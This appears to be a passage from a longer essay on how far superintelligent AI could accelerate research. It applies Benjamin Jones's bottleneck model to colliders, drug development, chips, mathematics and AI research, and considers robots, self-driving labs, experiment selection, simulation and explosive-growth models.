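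*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might go from human level to far beyond it, makes the same distinction. It argues that AI systems doing research could offset rising difficulty only in the cognitive part of the work, since they would still have to run experiments and collect data. Computing power helps with those tasks more in some fields than in others.

If Witten is right that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the Yang–Mills proof by the 1990s, a shortage of thought delayed it. The discovery of the Higgs boson had to wait for a suitable collider. Most problems are short of both thought and equipment, and AI can reduce a shortage of equipment indirectly, by designing something cheaper.

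### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones, the economist who wrote about the burden of knowledge, has a formula for how much the missing inputs matter. He divides research into many tasks and asks three questions about a field: what share of the tasks machines do (γ), how well they do them (M), and how strongly the tasks limit one another (θ). "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget then divides its money among the tasks in whatever way gives the fastest progress:

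growth rate of Z = ζ Z^(φ−1) D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1−γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, D is the budget and ζ is a constant. Machines cost μ, people earn w, and H is how productive people are. The same amount of work therefore costs μ/M from a machine and w/H from a person. The exponent φ−1 is −β in the research equation.

The formula depends heavily on θ, which determines how the results of the tasks are averaged. At θ = 1 it is an ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for failure on another. At θ = −1 it is a harmonic average, in which low values count most, so the average of 1 and infinity is only 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the worst task alone determines the result, just as a rocket without an engine can't fly however good its other parts are.

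Now let the machines become infinitely good at their tasks. The machine term in the brackets disappears. Dividing what is left by the result for research done wholly by people, where γ is zero, gives

speed-up = 1 / (1−γ)^(1/b)

At θ = −1, 1/b is 2, so research goes four times as fast if machines do half the tasks and a hundred times as fast if they do 90%. With strict bottlenecks, where θ is minus infinity, 1/b is 1, so research goes only twice as fast if machines do half the tasks and ten times as fast if they do 90%.

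The hundredfold speed-up is the product of two tenfold ones. Research becomes ten times as fast because nine-tenths of the work no longer takes any time, and the laboratory can do the remaining tenth ten times as fast by moving all its money to it. But if the remaining work is waiting for a planet to complete its orbit, extra money doesn't help, and the speed-up stays at tenfold even with θ at −1.

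Jones's published figures look different because he measures speed-ups relative to present-day research, which already uses machines. In his main example, machines do half the tasks but take only a third of the budget. At θ = −1, this implies research is already 1.78 times as fast as it would be with people alone. If AI then takes over 90% of the tasks people still do, people are left with 5% of the total. The formula above gives a speed-up of 400 compared with all-human research, and dividing by 1.78 gives his figure of 225. If AI takes over only a quarter of the human tasks, people are left with 37.5% of the total, and the same calculation gives his fourfold speed-up.

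The gains are much smaller if AI takes over no new tasks. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would speed up 2.25-fold. If AI could do only half of those tasks, and the rest still needed telescopes, buildings and materials, the speed-up would be 1.44-fold.

So in this model, how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For a tenfold speed-up at θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half the tasks people do now, even if it were infinitely good at them. If it took over 60%, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80%, about ten times would be enough.

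All of these are initial speed-ups. Jones holds Z fixed when he calculates them, and notes that later gains are smaller wherever φ is below 1, which is the same as β being above zero. As with any single jump in effort, rising difficulty then gradually eliminates the speed-up.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The best direct evidence on θ comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields in 2019. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But they measured how the contributions of different people combine, and thinking may not combine with equipment in the same way.

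Jones also argues that bottlenecks limit how much research speeds up, even when its tools far exceed human ability. In a talk, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he points out that statistical software takes seconds to do calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy ten times faster. He adds that telescopes and microscopes are almost infinitely better than the eye, but dark matter and many diseases remain unexplained. He expects AlphaFold to help with cancer drugs, but not to make their discovery ten times as fast.

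This argument is enough to rule out values of θ at or above zero, where an unlimited gain on any one task would make progress unlimited. That is a problem for MacAskill and Moorhouse, whose formula for thinking and equipment corresponds to θ = 0. But economics has no agreed unit of progress, and the argument is too weak to distinguish a θ of −0.5 from one of −5. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit is a thousandfold at −0.5, a hundredfold at −1 and about sixteenfold at −5.

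Tadepalli's baseline estimates of what unlimited AI labour could achieve in AI research fit Jones's formula with θ at roughly −0.6. If that value is right, bottlenecks in AI research are a little weaker than in Jones's median field. But the value is an assumption about how research tasks depend on one another, and nobody has measured it in an AI company.

### Placing the fields on the scale

The formula needs the share of each field's work that more thinking could do. Nobody has measured this properly, but the schedules and budgets of actual projects give rough values. The last two columns show the most that unlimited thinking could achieve:

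| Work | Share that thinking could do | Speed-up if money can't hurry the rest | Speed-up if it can (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's next collider | 20% (7 of 35 years) | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| AI research with fixed computers | 33% (the weight of staff in research effort) | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| A new drug | 41% (5.5 of 13.5 years) | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Denser chips | 50%, if new equipment takes one year of every two | 2 | 4 |
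| Research as a whole | 70% (the share of US research spending on labour) | 3.3 | 11 |
| Mathematics | nearly all | very large | very large |

Telescope work belongs in more than one place in this table. Building a new space telescope probably belongs near the collider, because the mirror, the tests and the launch take much of the time. Searching an existing archive of observations belongs near mathematics.

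The figures for AI research are the least certain. Those in the table apply if researchers need more computers for every extra experiment. If small experiments reveal nearly as much as large ones, the figures move most of the way towards those for mathematics. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well AI labour can replace computing power support opposite conclusions about which case is right.

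The shares can also change. Jones suggests measuring them by dividing real projects into tasks that can be graded separately. His example, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks, of which the best AI system at the time could do 21%. Similar tests for drug research or telescope design would be more useful than further arguments about θ. But new tools also tend to create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comment that in particle physics, computers took over enormous calculations while people continued to do a large share of the important tasks.

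Most of the low figures are based on the assumption that a superintelligence would leave the physical part of research as it is. It might change that part in at least four ways.

### Faster building

Robots could build colliders, telescopes, chip factories and data centres, all of which need large amounts of construction. They would make little difference to drug trials or mathematics.

Faster construction is potentially the most important way around the physical limits, but it has the weakest evidence. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that output per worker in American construction was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Robots do some repetitive jobs well. The power company AES introduced one in 2024 that it says can halve the time it takes to install solar panels. But that job repeats the same simple step thousands of times on open ground. A collider would probably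 be harder for robots to build, because it has thousands of different parts that must be installed in a tunnel.

Money and urgency can already shorten construction without robots. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with about 100,000 AI chips in roughly four months. But the building already existed and the chips were already in production. A new kind of magnet or mirror has neither advantage. Chan and colleagues say the time needed to create supply chains for specialised materials is one reason even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much.

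Faster construction would shorten a collider project only so far, because the collisions would still take 15 years. If superintelligence removed the planning and robots cut construction from 13 years to four, the project would take 19 years instead of 35. Robots could also shorten the collision period by building several colliders to run at the same time, but only if someone paid for them.

### Automated laboratories

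An automated or "self-driving" laboratory chooses experiments as well as carrying them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a cycle in which software selects an experiment based on the results so far and turns it into instructions for robots. The robots carry it out, and the software analyses the data, updates its model and selects the next experiment. Researchers have used such laboratories to find catalysts, improve chemical reactions and engineer proteins, and they increasingly use language models to operate the equipment.

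An automated lab can run experiments quickly but analyze the results unreliably. In 2023 A-Lab, a robotic lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days of continuous work. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that it hadn't made any new materials, mainly because the software had misidentified its products. More capable AI could probably fix that problem, since it is a failure of reasoning rather than of equipment.

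Automated laboratories should help most with materials and chemistry. They could search for better superconductors for collider magnets, light-sensitive coatings for chip factories and compounds for drug companies to test. They would not shorten the time patients spend in a trial.

### Experiments that yield more information

Choosing better experiments can save time even if each one takes as long as before. The evidence for this is much better. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 33 measurements of how many fewer experiments are needed to reach a given result in materials science and chemistry when software chooses them. Most of the software used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks a next experiment that seems likely to give a good or informative result.

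In the median case, the software needed one-sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 100, and tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust. Only seven of the figures came from new physical experiments; the rest came from old data or simulations. Those seven showed larger reductions, with a median factor of 18, but three of them came from one series of studies of the same printed structure.

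Most of the comparisons behind the sixfold saving were with experiments chosen at random, which is not how chemists choose them. When the only variable was the temperature of a reaction, human experts found the best value in 13 or 14 trials and the software found it in ten, a 1.3-fold saving.

A harder test compared how well software and 50 expert chemists could increase the yield of a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the software overtook their average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. This is good evidence that people miss good solutions in problems with many variables. A superintelligence that also understood the chemistry might avoid the software's slow start.

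Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage usually peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because the order of the experiments matters less once they have covered most of the possibilities.

Choosing experiments better could still raise Jones's limits a lot. For research as a whole, the limit was 3.3-fold if money can't speed up the physical work. Cutting the number of experiments needed by a factor of six would raise that to 20-fold, while a factor of 1.3 would raise it only to 4.3-fold. Nobody knows how large the saving would be for a superintelligence, but it could easily matter more than whether θ is −1 or the bottlenecks are strict.

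The method should also help AI researchers, who have to choose among many possible training runs. It is less useful for clinical trials, where one experiment can last years and companies can't try a hundred variations on patients. It is also less useful in astronomy, where researchers can choose which stars to observe but can't experiment on them.

### Simulation

A simulation can replace an experiment if researchers know the laws involved and have enough computing power to calculate their consequences. Chip engineers already simulate a circuit before they manufacture it. In 2025, Buchli and colleagues trained a controller for LIGO in simulation, and it then worked on the real instrument. This suggests that AI could do much of the work of developing telescopes and accelerators before anyone builds the hardware.

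Materials science has the longest lists of predictions. In his talk, Jones describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that learned from the known stable materials and predicted about ten times as many new ones. He compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors, and GNoME to labeling the doors. Someone still has to make each material and test whether it is useful.

Simulation is least useful when researchers want to test the laws it is based on. 4gravitons' *Getting It Right vs Getting It Done* (2024), a post on a physics blog, explains why calculations can't replace the LHC. Physicists predict the results of collisions so that they can compare the predictions with what happens. If a prediction fails, they may need a new theory. A simulation based on the Standard Model would only produce what the Standard Model implies, so it couldn't show that the model was wrong.

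The problem in drug research is instead that biologists don't know all the rules a simulated patient would have to follow. AI can learn some of them from past trials and genetic records, but its predictions are likely to be worst for drugs that resemble nothing in the data. In AI research, small training runs act as a kind of simulation of large ones, and the main uncertainty is again how well they predict something new.

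### Whether difficulty cancels intelligence in each field

Rising difficulty comes closest to cancelling the whole speed-up in the case of record-breaking colliders. If the next machine follows its current plan, superintelligence would bring its results forward by only a few years. Physicists would still get more from existing data, though, and cheaper ways to accelerate particles could arrive decades early. The main obstacle is a bottleneck rather than a shortage of ideas, so a cheaper machine could remove it.

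A temporary speed-up seems much more likely than none in both astronomy and drug research. Astronomers would get a burst of discoveries from their archives and would then wait for new instruments. Eroom's law suggests that drug research might get no faster if AI supplied only more compounds, but a lack of speed-up is less likely if AI could predict which drugs would fail. Neither field produces much that would speed up its own research, so runaway acceleration would have to come from outside these fields.

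In chips, research gets harder too slowly to cancel much of the speed-up. With an *r* of 2 or more after full automation, progress could in principle accelerate until it reached the physical limit on how small chip components can be, possibly after a very large improvement. In practice, the need to build factories would slow progress unless AI also automated their construction.

Mathematics is the clearest case against the strongest form of the diminishing-returns argument, because mathematical research had already begun to speed up by late 2026. The speed-up may fade as AI systems use up the problems that existing theories can solve, though nobody knows how long that would take. Proving theorems doesn't directly make AI systems faster at proving more, so lasting acceleration would depend on progress in AI.

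AI research is the only one of the six fields where the evidence leaves both runaway acceleration and an early slowdown quite plausible. A temporary speed-up is likely either way, since even an *r* of 0.3 allowed about three years of progress in 14 months.

### Whether a fast field could pull the others along

If AI research did accelerate, its products could speed up the slower fields, which could in turn speed up AI research by providing better chips and more money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, advances in one field raise the productivity of research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

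In their simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the economic loop in a similar way. A shortage of computing power or data may stop AI from improving itself, but higher output can pay for more of both.

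Other economists expect the slow parts to limit growth for much longer. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, whose research equation appears throughout this debate, and Christopher Tonetti study automation's contribution to past American growth. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have, so automation helps mainly by moving work to machines, which improve quickly. But the tasks not yet automated are weak links that limit total output. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their model has output only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

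The two groups' figures, six years and most of a century, are far apart, but the groups agree on more than this suggests. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks matter little if automation is fast enough. They therefore disagree mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks. Past automation may be a poor guide to this, since no earlier machine could learn new tasks as AI systems do. But Anthropic's rapid progress in automating its development work, from 1% to 26%, is weak evidence of how quickly AI will take over work in laboratories and on building sites.

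The six-year result also can't be taken literally for the slower fields. Building CERN's next collider should take 13 years, and a typical drug spends eight years in trials and review, so in the model growth would become infinite before anyone finished either. A model of the whole economy has to leave out such delays or average over them. If the delays are real, these fields would speed up less and later than the model implies.

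Benjamin Jones adds that bottlenecks may occur at two levels, with slow tasks holding back each field and slow fields holding back the economy. Someone who avoids cancer can still die of heart disease, so much longer lives would require progress on many diseases at once. For the same reason, a hundredfold speed-up in mathematics would add little to average living standards if energy, housing and medicine improved at their old pace.

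Computers have already provided one long test of the pull. They improved exponentially for decades, and astronomers, particle physicists and drug companies all used them heavily. Computers made some discoveries possible, such as the planet around 51 Pegasi and AlphaFold's protein structures, but none of these fields began to improve nearly as fast as chips did. AI could have a stronger effect because it can take over far more kinds of task than earlier computers could. If it does, the pull would probably appear first in chip design, since AI companies have the money and motive to pay for new factories, and better chips would relieve the shortage of computing power in AI research. Drug chemistry and instrument design could follow fairly soon. Colliders would probably come last, because they take the longest to build and have no customers.
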